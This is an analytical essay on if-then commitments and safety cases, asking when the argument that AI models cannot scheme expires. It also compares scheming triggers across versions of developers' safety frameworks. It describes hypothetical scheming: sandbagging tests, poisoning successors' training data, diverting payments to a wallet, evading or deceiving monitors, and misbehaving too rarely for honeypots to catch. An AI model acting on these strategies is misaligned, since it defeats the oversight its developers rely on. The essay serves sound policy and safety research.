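# If-then commitments and the expiry of the argument that AI models cannot yet scheme

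## What an if-then commitment is and why an inability argument needs one

An if-then commitment is a promise about future AI models. A developer or regulator names a capability, specifies the protections a model with that capability requires, and accepts that development or release will wait until those protections are ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first detailed policies of this kind in 2023 and 2024. Much of the discussion of these policies has concerned people misusing AI, for example to build biological weapons. Another danger is that a model might itself deceive the people who oversee it. Developers have mostly responded to this concern by showing that their models lack the ability to do so. They or regulators could use an if-then commitment to specify in advance when that argument will no longer be sufficient and what must replace it.

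### Scheming

Scheming is a kind of deception in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its aims or abilities. Many sources call this deceptive alignment. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the testing organisation Apollo Research, requires three conditions to hold at once. The system has objectives that differ from the intended ones. It conceals them, behaving well under scrutiny and acting on its real goals when the risk of detection is low or the prize is large enough. It also plans over several steps instead of merely reacting. Older definitions covered only scheming during training, but Balesni and colleagues widened the term because a model might also arrive at such a strategy while in use.

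In one of their examples, a model with very dangerous hacking skills could underperform on purpose in a test, so that its developer rates it a medium risk. In another, a model that helps to build its own successor could slip bad data into the successor's training. Either could happen without a public release, so an argument that a model is safe also has to cover its use inside the company.

### The inability argument

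Engineers in aviation and nuclear power make such arguments in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe its four parts: an objective (such as a maximum yearly chance of a mass-casualty event), the argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

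A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and handling severe risks from its most capable models. It covers all of those models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. A developer can base a safety case on its framework by arguing that the model falls below all of the framework's danger thresholds. The developer must then also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe, because the framework may not explain this.

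Arguing from thresholds in this way is an inability argument: the model is safe because it lacks the capabilities to cause the harm, whatever its goals. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires that the model be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To show this, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs easier stand-in tasks, so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans. Developers train the model on those tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, and check that it still fails.

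The conclusion follows only if the training brings out everything the model can do, the model will not pick up the missing skills during deployment, and the red team is roughly as inventive as a real attacker. Clymer and colleagues think the last condition could be hard to justify, since no red team will find the best supporting software for every task.

What makes the argument convenient is easiest to see in a formula. Balesni and colleagues split the risk from scheming into three factors:

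P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes)

A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. If a developer could show that the chance that a model can scheme is at most one in a thousand, the total risk would also be at most one in a thousand, even if a capable model were certain to scheme and succeed. (The figure is only an illustration, and Balesni and colleagues expect that any real estimates would be badly calibrated.) They call the argument that a model cannot scheme "scheming inability". They call a second argument "harm inability", in which the developer argues that the last factor is small because the model is too weak to do catastrophic damage even if it schemes and nobody tries to stop it.

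Neither route depends on the middle factor, the model's goals, so nobody has to prove that those goals are good. That helped considerably in 2024 because, in the judgment of Balesni and colleagues, the science of showing that a model is aligned with its developers was too immature to support a safety case. Capability tests already existed, however, and developers relied mainly on them.

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rest on inability arguments and later ones to need something else, because models that keep improving will eventually cross the thresholds. Clymer and colleagues described three arguments that are likely to follow, in order. The first is control, where the developer argues that monitoring and other restrictions would stop a model that tried to do harm. The second is trustworthiness, the claim that a model could cause harm but reliably will not. The third is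 deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

Control may not last either. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that control also depends on limited capability, because the red team has to be at least as good at the attack as the model is. The paper concludes that safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems will have to rest on trustworthiness. Developers would then have to address the question of the model's intentions, which the inability argument had let them skip.

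It is harder to notice when an inability argument stops holding for scheming than for, say, designing a virus. A model that can scheme may also be able to sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test. Its failures would then look just like those of a model that is really incapable. In November 2024, Balesni and colleagues already thought frontier systems were on the verge of the reasoning that scheming requires, though in a form that people could still oversee with dedicated effort.

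A safety case can include an expiry condition. The sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketched allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus a margin for additional training. Once a model has used up those allowances, the developer must write a new case. This condition applies to a single system and doesn't specify what the new argument should be. An if-then commitment can specify in advance, for every model a company builds, when a new argument is needed and what it should be.

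### Karnofsky's form

Karnofsky (2024) sets out the general form of an if-then commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2024. If an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to have them ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire, meaning a trigger for the protections. The promise to delay is what makes this a commitment, since without it a company could detect the capability, find its protections unfinished and release the model anyway.

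His worked example is the risk that a model could stand in for an expert adviser and so let more people make chemical or biological weapons. His trigger is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon with a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. He describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise.

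The developer may release such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that a model is approaching the trigger.

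The ideal experiment to test whether a model helps novices build a weapon would give them basic equipment and the model, tell them to build one, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Developers can approximate it with harmless substitutes, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat and turn the transcripts into quicker tests.

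Most tests in 2024 were simpler still. They set tasks strictly easier than the real one, such as questions about biology, so that a poor score suggested the model was well short of the trigger. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached the trigger, because a model can answer exam questions and still be a poor laboratory adviser. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, which would require the protections once tests suggest that the trigger is near. Anthropic's first policy included such a buffer, calling for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, and aiming for a sixfold safety margin.

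People can agree to an if-then commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect such models soon can expect protections soon, while those who expect them in decades, or never, can expect to fund little more than some testing. The commitment also helps a company plan, because the company can estimate when the trigger will arrive and hire security staff accordingly.

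Karnofsky described the work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and protections of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He wrote that if AI progress was fast, nobody should assume the commitments would be mature enough to contain the danger. He doubted that anyone could ever completely rule out a trigger capability in a given model. He also expected companies to break voluntary promises when large commercial opportunities were at stake, even if those promises contained no escape clauses.

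Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Readers may reasonably discount his favourable account of the companies' early policies because of these ties. They have less reason to discount his warnings, including his view that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

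### Where the idea came from

Companies had such policies before the name became common. Transformer, a publication about AI, credits METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others, with pioneering the approach. In September 2023, Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI safety levels loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them.

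OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company would deploy a model only if its risk after protections was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, listed capability levels and possible protections. As Karnofsky noted, its first version left the company to choose the protections for each level case by case, so the conditions were more definite than the responses.

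Bengio, Hinton and colleagues used the phrase in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version published in *Science* on 20 May 2024). They wanted governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and that relax if progress slows. In the meantime, they wanted companies to lay out detailed "if-then" commitments and let independent experts scrutinise them. In his acknowledgements, Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper that he links to but does not name, very probably this one.

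Bengio and colleagues also saw the difficulty scheming would pose. They wrote that once models have highly dangerous capabilities, developers will need ways to assess a model's propensity to use them, and that behavioural tests may fail because a model might act differently under evaluation.

On 21 May 2024, a day after the *Science* publication, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had accepted a common version of the idea at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The commitments are voluntary, and the policy archive AGORA reproduces them in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which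 severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protections, and to explain how the company would check whether a model had crossed a threshold or was close to one.

In the extreme, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The text also says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is useful because it counts against thresholds too vague to test. Companies may still define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

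The UK government's press release on the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gave misuse by "bad actors" as an example of the risks companies would measure. When the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In a joint statement, they recognised that a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, including by deception, could pose a severe risk. The companies' text does not mention deception, and each signatory could decide for itself whether to write a threshold for it.

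### From weapons to scheming

Karnofsky's main example, too, is about human misuse. His primer mentions autonomous models only in passing, and he left a fuller list of triggers to a second Carnegie paper, Karnofsky (2024), published that December. If-then commitments are harder to apply to scheming. A test for weapons capabilities relies on the model trying, or on training being able to make it try, but a scheming model may benefit from failing. The protections needed also differ, because refusal training and secure storage keep users and thieves away from a dangerous capability, whereas a scheming model is already operating inside the company, perhaps working on the company's own research.

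Companies can dispute whether a trigger has been met if nobody wrote it down in advance. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment from 2020 that would have paused AI development once a model showed what looked like deception or pretended to be aligned. It argues that companies should pause now because models have since done that or come close. But no company had signed such a commitment, and "what looks like deceptive behaviour" is loose enough that a company could dispute nearly any example. The writer also admits to not knowing which protections would be appropriate, so the pause has no stated condition for ending.

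A developer could try to fix in advance the date or condition at which "it cannot scheme" stops counting as a reason to call a model safe. It would have to name the capability that ends the argument and a test that can detect it. It would also have to say what evidence and protections must then replace the inability argument, and who may change those terms once they become burdensome.

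## Which capabilities would end the argument that a model cannot scheme

A developer must define what scheming requires before it can say when a model will be able to scheme. Balesni and colleagues call the basic ability "scheming reasoning". Given a goal and a strong incentive, the model must be able to realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it and can affect whether it succeeds. It must then be able to choose and carry out a response, which may be to play along and bide its time, to evade or disable the oversight, or to change what the other party wants.

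### What would defeat each argument

The scheming inability argument holds only as long as a model fails well-designed tests of the reasoning that scheming requires. How much a good score matters depends on whether anyone can see that reasoning. The reasoning is visible if a person or another AI monitoring the model can easily spot the scheme in what it writes. It is obfuscated if the text is in code or does not mean what it appears to mean. It is hidden if nobody monitors the model's scratchpad, or if the model does all the reasoning in its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer).

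Hidden reasoning looks more plausible now than it did in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Solving maths problems isn't scheming, but a model that can reason this much without writing would need to write down less of a plan.

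The scheming inability argument also depends on the assumption that a model that cannot scheme cannot cause the harms associated with scheming, which can be false. Balesni and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. A malicious employee could do the same to a model that would never have thought of the plan. A developer would therefore also have to show that nobody had tampered with the training data, or that other protections would catch the result.

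Harm inability depends on what a scheming model could do. Developers already test for some of these abilities, such as hacking and weapons development, because people might misuse them. Balesni and colleagues add three that such tests usually leave out: sabotaging other AI systems, for instance by poisoning the training data of a safety monitor; sabotaging research by faking the results of an evaluation; and persuading or coercing a powerful individual into extreme action.

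The argument assumes that the developer's list of routes to harm is complete, and there is no agreed way to check this. If even one route works in testing, the argument fails. However, the developer can limit the claim to one setting. For example, a model with superhuman persuasion skills could not use them if its only job were to sort items into categories and it had no scratchpad.

In a harm control argument, the developer concedes that the model has both abilities and relies on restrictions. The argument requires a red team that is better at attacking the restrictions than the model is and has good reasons to look for the worst flaws. The restrictions must also keep working over time, and the model weights must not be stolen. If one serious attack gets through, the argument fails until the developer repairs the gap. Evidence that the model had become a better attacker than the red team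 would undermine the argument for longer, and Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out.

They allow evidence about alignment only as support for one of these three arguments. A developer might place the model in "honeypots", staged situations that seem to offer it a real chance to gain power or escape oversight, and find that it behaves well. This assumes that the honeypots are varied enough and that the model is not behaving well just to pass. A model that could not recognise a honeypot might still pass by misbehaving only rarely, say once in 10,000 opportunities. A test with 1,000 honeypots would then have about a 9.5 percent chance of catching it at least once, while a million real opportunities would produce about 100 acts of sabotage. Developers could also argue that their training process is unlikely to produce a schemer, but they would need to have studied most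 of the features of training that might produce one.

Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which both inability arguments fail. A developer wants to use an agent to build training data for other models. The agent can finish tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours, a level the researchers expected agents to reach by early 2026. The researchers worry that the agent will replace some payment addresses in a set of invoices with that of a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, so that a model trained on the data later misdirects money. The developer cannot claim scheming inability, because the agent does well on tests of visible scheming reasoning, has some ability to obfuscate, and works unwatched for long stretches. The developer cannot claim harm inability either, because the agent succeeds about half the time when testers tell it to attempt the wallet attack in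 a simulation, so the developer has to turn to control.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raises a more basic objection from safety engineering, that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy and neglect the rest of a system's life. The paper points out that aerospace systems are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that test flights are only one check among many. Inability arguments are especially open to this objection because they rest on what a finished model fails to do. When such an argument expires, a developer that relied on it may have no record of careful choices during training to put in its place.

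### When an inability argument expires

If a harm requires capabilities A and B together, the inability argument survives until a model has both, so the trigger belongs on whichever arrives last. If either capability is enough, the argument expires when the first one arrives. With T standing for the date at which a capability arrives:

Both needed: expiry = the later of T(A) and T(B)

Either sufficient: expiry = the earlier of T(A) and T(B)

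Catastrophe through scheming combines the two patterns. On the account of Balesni and colleagues, it takes scheming reasoning and at least one route to serious harm:

Expiry = the later of T(scheming reasoning) and T(first route to harm)

Suppose scheming reasoning arrives in month 6, the ability to sabotage AI research in month 10, and the ability to manipulate a head of government in month 20. From month 6, the developer can no longer argue scheming inability but can still argue harm inability. From month 10 it can argue neither, so the date of the third capability doesn't matter. If the ability to sabotage research had arrived in month 3, the developer would have lost both arguments by month 6.

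Nobody knows in advance the order in which models will acquire these capabilities, and some mistakes about it are worse than others. When a harm requires both A and B, a developer that sets its trigger on A alone may act too early, which costs money, but never too late. When either is enough, a trigger on A alone misses a model that acquires B first. It is also dangerous to treat a capability as necessary when it isn't. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the study of models that might survive and spread on their own. Researchers disagree about whether such a model would need to be able to copy itself. If it would not, a developer that waited for self-copying would act too late.

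Stix and colleagues also point out that a model might fall below the threshold for each capability yet be dangerous because of the combination, for example if it is fairly good at both hiding its actions and hacking. Thresholds set separately for each capability usually do not account for this. Balesni and colleagues recommend drawing a graph of the relevant capabilities and how they depend on one another before designing any tests, a step they note evaluators usually skip.

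### Why weapons advice is easier to write a trigger for

A trigger for scheming has four problems that a trigger for weapons advice mostly does not. The best known is that the model may hide that it has crossed the threshold. According to the law firm CMS's summary of what AISI knew at the end of 2025, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), models could sometimes sandbag when testers prompted them to, but there was not yet evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. A developer whose trigger has to last for years cannot count on that remaining true.

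Companies also want the abilities that scheming requires. A developer can try to limit a model's knowledge of pathogens by changing its training, and most customers would never notice. But agents are more useful when they can plan far ahead and understand their own circumstances well. A company can hardly promise to keep these abilities out of its products, and its ordinary research will strengthen them.

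These capabilities also grow gradually, so there may be no day on which a model becomes able to scheme. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggest handling gradual growth by dividing a dangerous capability into "precursory" capabilities and sorting these into zones that lead up to a red line. Developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it, before deployment. The paper's examples are mainly hacking, weapons and persuasion. The visible, obfuscated and hidden forms of scheming reasoning would also fit this approach, although a model need not acquire them in that order.

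Finally, the harm a scheming model can do depends on the access people give it. Advice on making a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone can read it, but a scheming model with no tools and no influence over anything important can do little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists factors that affect the risk of losing control, including the importance of the systems a model interacts with and the model's permissions, such as authority to run code or move money. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise notes that agents can do more harm when they have more access and the stakes are higher. A capability threshold that ignores access will therefore be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

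### Three kinds of trigger

A direct trigger is the ability a model must lack for the inability argument to hold. The obvious candidate is stealth, a model's ability to get around basic oversight without being noticed. Google DeepMind has built a scheming safety case on tests of stealth and situational awareness. A direct trigger has the clearest connection to the danger, because overseers have a good chance of stopping a model that cannot get past even simple monitoring.

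Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities a model would need to escape human control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. They note that even the categories change. Google DeepMind's researchers grouped deceptive alignment with persuasion in 2024, then made it a separate subject with its own subdivisions a year later. A stealthy model also has more reason to fail a stealth test on purpose than any other test.

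A proxy trigger uses something easier to observe that should arrive at about the same time as the ability to scheme. The usual choice is the ability to automate AI research. Developers want this ability and use their models for research every day, so they see far more of it than a short test would show. A model that concealed it would have to perform badly at valuable work for months. The choice also makes sense because a model doing a company's research has many chances to interfere with its successors.

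However, a model may not develop the proxy capability and the dangerous one at the same time. It might learn to deceive a weak monitor long before it could replace a research team, and then the trigger would come too late. It could also become an excellent researcher while remaining very bad at hiding anything, and then the company would adopt protections before it needed them. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and a developer that chooses the proxy does so without knowing the answer.

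A trigger based on reliance and access depends on what people let the model do. For example, it could take effect when a company first lets a model change its training code without human review. Stix and colleagues describe factors that such a trigger could use, though they present them as a way to limit risk now, not as an if-then commitment. They recommend considering the deployment context, the model's "affordances" (the tools and opportunities it could use to affect the world) and its permissions. A military system that transcribes old documents and one that helps select targets share an environment, but only the second is high-stakes. They also count AI research as high-stakes.

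A model cannot sandbag a trigger based on access, because whether an agent has permission to change training code is a fact about the company that an auditor could check in its records. Such a trigger also suits an argument that expires once a model has what it needs to scheme, since access is one of those things and the only one the developer directly controls. A developer that withholds access can still make a limited harm inability argument after the general one has failed.

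That control may be weaker than it looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes commercial pressure on companies to cut back on safeguards such as limited permissions when these are costly or slow to develop. Stix and colleagues warn that an advanced model might manipulate users into granting it more access, and Balesni and colleagues warn that a highly autonomous one might gain access nobody meant to give it. Access alone also does not show whether a model is dangerous, so the trigger would apply equally to a harmless program with the same permissions.

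The best commitment would probably use access to decide when a company must produce evidence, and a direct test to decide how much evidence it needs. The proxy could then serve as a backstop. If a model can do most of a research team's work, the company should stop relying on the argument that the model cannot scheme, regardless of the stealth test results.

### What people proposed in 2024

Scientists had proposed a red line for deception before most companies had written a framework. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to the announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories to the meeting's statement, including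 the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines. The first four cover systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. The fifth, on deception, is that no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four.

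This trigger applies directly to what a system is able to do, so a system can meet it before it deceives anyone. It mentions likelihood as well as capability, so it covers both models that hide their intentions and models that hide their skills. It is narrower than scheming, though, because deception about anything outside the other four lines does not count, and a model that quietly falsified safety research might never cross it.

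The signatories named no test and did not say how often counts as "consistently". The designers of a system that had crossed this line would also believe it had not. To address this, the statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, says developers must demonstrate this to the authorities in their own countries. For deception, that would require positive evidence that the designers understand the system, which a model's failure on a capability test cannot provide.

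Nine months after Beijing, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six triggers, none of which concerns deception. Two are about helping people make chemical and biological weapons, either a novice making a basic one or a state programme of moderate means developing advanced ones. Two more are about hacking. The fifth is a dramatic fall in the cost of professional persuasion, and the sixth is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. "Evasion of oversight" appears only near the end, in a list of further possibilities.

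He gives five criteria for a good tripwire:

- It should connect to a plausible account of how the capability would harm society.
- The protections should be difficult enough to need advance preparation. If they are cheap, a company can simply adopt them now.
- Without them the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
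- The description should be precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

A deception tripwire would seem to meet most of these criteria. One of Karnofsky's examples of a protection that is hard to build is assurance against "rogue" AI, meaning systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. The limit eval is the problem, because a sandbagging model could fail it on purpose.

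He does not explain why he left deception out, but he says he dropped some candidates because another tripwire could serve as a proxy or an early warning. Automated AI research appears to be that tripwire for deception. He writes that when a model reaches it, it might be important to have a plan for avoiding and detecting rogue behaviour, ideally one with wide support among alignment researchers. Relying on this tripwire for deception works only if models cannot scheme effectively before they can automate research.

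### Five questions for any commitment

Anyone can put the following questions to a published commitment on scheming:

1. Does it name a capability?
2. Does it name a measurement of that capability?
3. Does it fix a value or condition that counts as reaching the trigger?
4. Does it name the replacement evidence the developer must then produce?
5. Does it fix a consequence if that evidence is missing?

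The clause below is an illustration. No company has adopted it, and its numbers are invented.

> *Stealth.* Before a model works on our research code, we will instruct it to complete 50 forbidden side tasks, such as planting a flaw in a program, while our standard monitor watches. If it completes 10 or more without raising an alarm, we will no longer cite inability to scheme as a reason to consider it safe. We will then publish a test in which an outside red team, directing the model, gets past our full protections in at most 1 of 100 attempts. Until we do, the model will not work on our research code.

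In the clause, the capability is stealth, the measurement is the 50 side tasks, and the threshold is 10. The replacement evidence is the red team's result, which has its own pass mark. If that evidence is missing, the model gets no access to the research code.

Small changes in wording would undo the commitment. If "10 or more" became "a significant number", a company whose model completed 15 tasks could say that 15 was not significant. Without its final sentence, the company could leave the red-team test unfinished for a year and keep using the model.

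Five good answers make it possible to tell whether a company has kept its commitment, but the thresholds could still be wrong. A model that deliberately underperformed could complete only three tasks and never reach the trigger. The pass mark is also weaker than it looks, because one success in 100 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 percent. At that rate, a model that made thousands of changes to the research code would have many chances to succeed.

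## The triggers developers wrote for deception and scheming

Google DeepMind has written a trigger based on the abilities a model would need for scheming. Other large developers have been less direct. Anthropic first used a trigger based on a model's ability to automate AI research, and in February 2026 added one that depends partly on how much people rely on the model. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 named deceptive behaviour but set no threshold for it, and xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit on a model's score on an honesty test. Three of the five questions above concern the "if" part of a commitment: whether it names a capability, whether it names a measurement, and whether it sets the value at which the trigger is reached.

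### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the capability levels at which a model may pose severe risk unless the company adds protections. To set one, its staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities each requires. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model below every level counts as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to such harm. This is an inability argument, and it expires when a model reaches any of the levels.

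Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, had no level for scheming. It had one for autonomy, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. That ability might be very useful to a scheming model, but Google DeepMind described the danger as what such a model could do "if misused". It also treated the automation of AI research as something malicious people might exploit. "Misaligned AI" appeared only in a list of possible future additions, with a remark that systems acting against humans might require new tests and protections.

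Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, contained the first triggers for scheming. Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive alignment, which it described as AI systems purposefully undermining human control, but gave no opinion on how likely this was. The section had two levels, both based on "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out means to an end.

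A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional protections, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness here means the ability to work out and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and stealth means the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches Level 2 when it has enough of both that the company "cannot detect or rule out the risk" even while monitoring what the model writes, including its scratchpad.

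Level 1 marks the end of the inability argument. Google DeepMind proposed to respond at that point with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and Level 2 marks the point at which monitoring would no longer be enough. Few commitments specify when the safeguard that replaces inability would stop working. Level 2 roughly matches the obfuscated and hidden forms of reasoning that Balesni and colleagues had described three months earlier.

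Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy level in the same version and explained in a footnote that the new section covered most of the advanced risk. This was probably a better way to address scheming, since a trigger based on self-copying could come too late.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the second edition that year. It kept the definitions of both levels but now described them as "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and it set no criteria for deciding whether the risk from a model that reached them was acceptable. It also left misalignment out of the list of risk domains that the company's assessments had to identify and analyse. An illustrative trigger does not commit a company to anything, so for about seven months Google DeepMind made no firm promise based on its precise-sounding language about scheming.

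The company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), contrasted the earlier approach with new procedures for models that can speed up AI research. It described the instrumental reasoning levels as warnings for "when an AI model starts to think deceptively". That description is not quite accurate, because both levels concerned what a model's reasoning would enable it to do, and even an honest model could reach either.

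Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, put the trigger back into effect at a lower rank. Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness. Its definition is the same as Level 1's, except that a model must now be able to "discover" relevant details of its setting, where earlier versions used "work out".

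| Version | Trigger for scheming | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None | Possible future addition |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Level 1: enough situational awareness and stealth that "we cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control. Level 2: the same doubt remains even with monitoring. | Two Critical Capability Levels |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Both levels, with the same definitions | Illustration only |
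| 3.1 (April 2026) | Level 1 with one verb changed; no Level 2 | One Tracked Capability Level |

Version 3.1 dropped Level 2. Its list of changes records that Google DeepMind merged the "previous exploratory Misalignment risk domain" with the one for AI research, but does not mention the lost level. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall, particularly because of the new tracked levels. That is fair for Level 1, since an operative trigger at a lower rank is more useful than an illustration at a higher one. The loss of Level 2 is harder to defend, because that level was meant for the kind of growth in unwritten reasoning that AISI reported later in 2026.

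Google DeepMind promises periodic assessments of misalignment risk for any model that reaches the tracked level, and these can take the weakness of the company's monitoring into account. But learning to evade monitoring would not by itself move a model to a new level. The next levels concern AI research, so a model could be extremely good at hiding its reasoning and stay at the lower level because it was a mediocre researcher.

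The change of rank also removed an early warning. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds only for its Critical Capability Levels. These thresholds are test results or other signs that a model may soon reach a level. The company will still test how close a model is to the tracked level, but the framework does not call for an alert before a model reaches it.

### What "cannot rule out" does to a trigger

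Most weapons triggers apply when a model has a particular capability, whereas the stealth trigger applies when the company cannot show that the model lacks one. Uncertainty about what the model can do is therefore enough to activate the stealth trigger, but not most weapons triggers.

Suppose testers give a model 50 separate chances to slip past a simple monitor, and it fails every time. Nobody could say that the model had demonstrated stealth. But if a model fails all of n independent attempts, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true success rate is below a certain limit:

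Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The limit is about 6 percent for 50 attempts and about 0.3 percent for 1,000. A company that needs to rule out a success rate of 1 percent has done so after 1,000 attempts but not after 50. Under a trigger that requires demonstrated ability, the model would be below the threshold in both cases.

This wording also handles sandbagging better. The calculation assumes that the model was trying to succeed. If the testers have reason to think it was not, they can't use its 50 failures to put an upper limit on its ability, and a company reading the trigger honestly would have to treat it as reached. If the trigger instead required a minimum score, the same failures would mean it had not been reached.

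The weakness is that Google DeepMind does not say what would count as ruling something out, and gives neither a success rate nor a level of confidence. A strict reading of the phrase might cover every capable model, since Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever completely rule out a trigger capability, while a loose reading might cover none. The word "we" lets the company choose between these readings, and a company that tests carelessly may become confident more easily than one that tests thoroughly.

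Two other words leave similar room for interpretation. The model must have "enough" of both abilities, and how much is enough depends on the same judgement about human control. It must also be able to get around "basic" oversight, and what counts as basic may change as companies improve their routine monitoring. If the monitoring that counted as an extra protection in 2025 becomes standard, a model might need considerably more stealth to reach the trigger in 2027, even though the text is the same.

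The trigger also requires both situational awareness and stealth, so it takes effect only once the model has enough of each. This seems right for deliberate scheming, because a model that can't tell when it is being watched will find it hard to hide. But the trigger could still miss a model that evades oversight through a habit learned in training, without understanding its circumstances.

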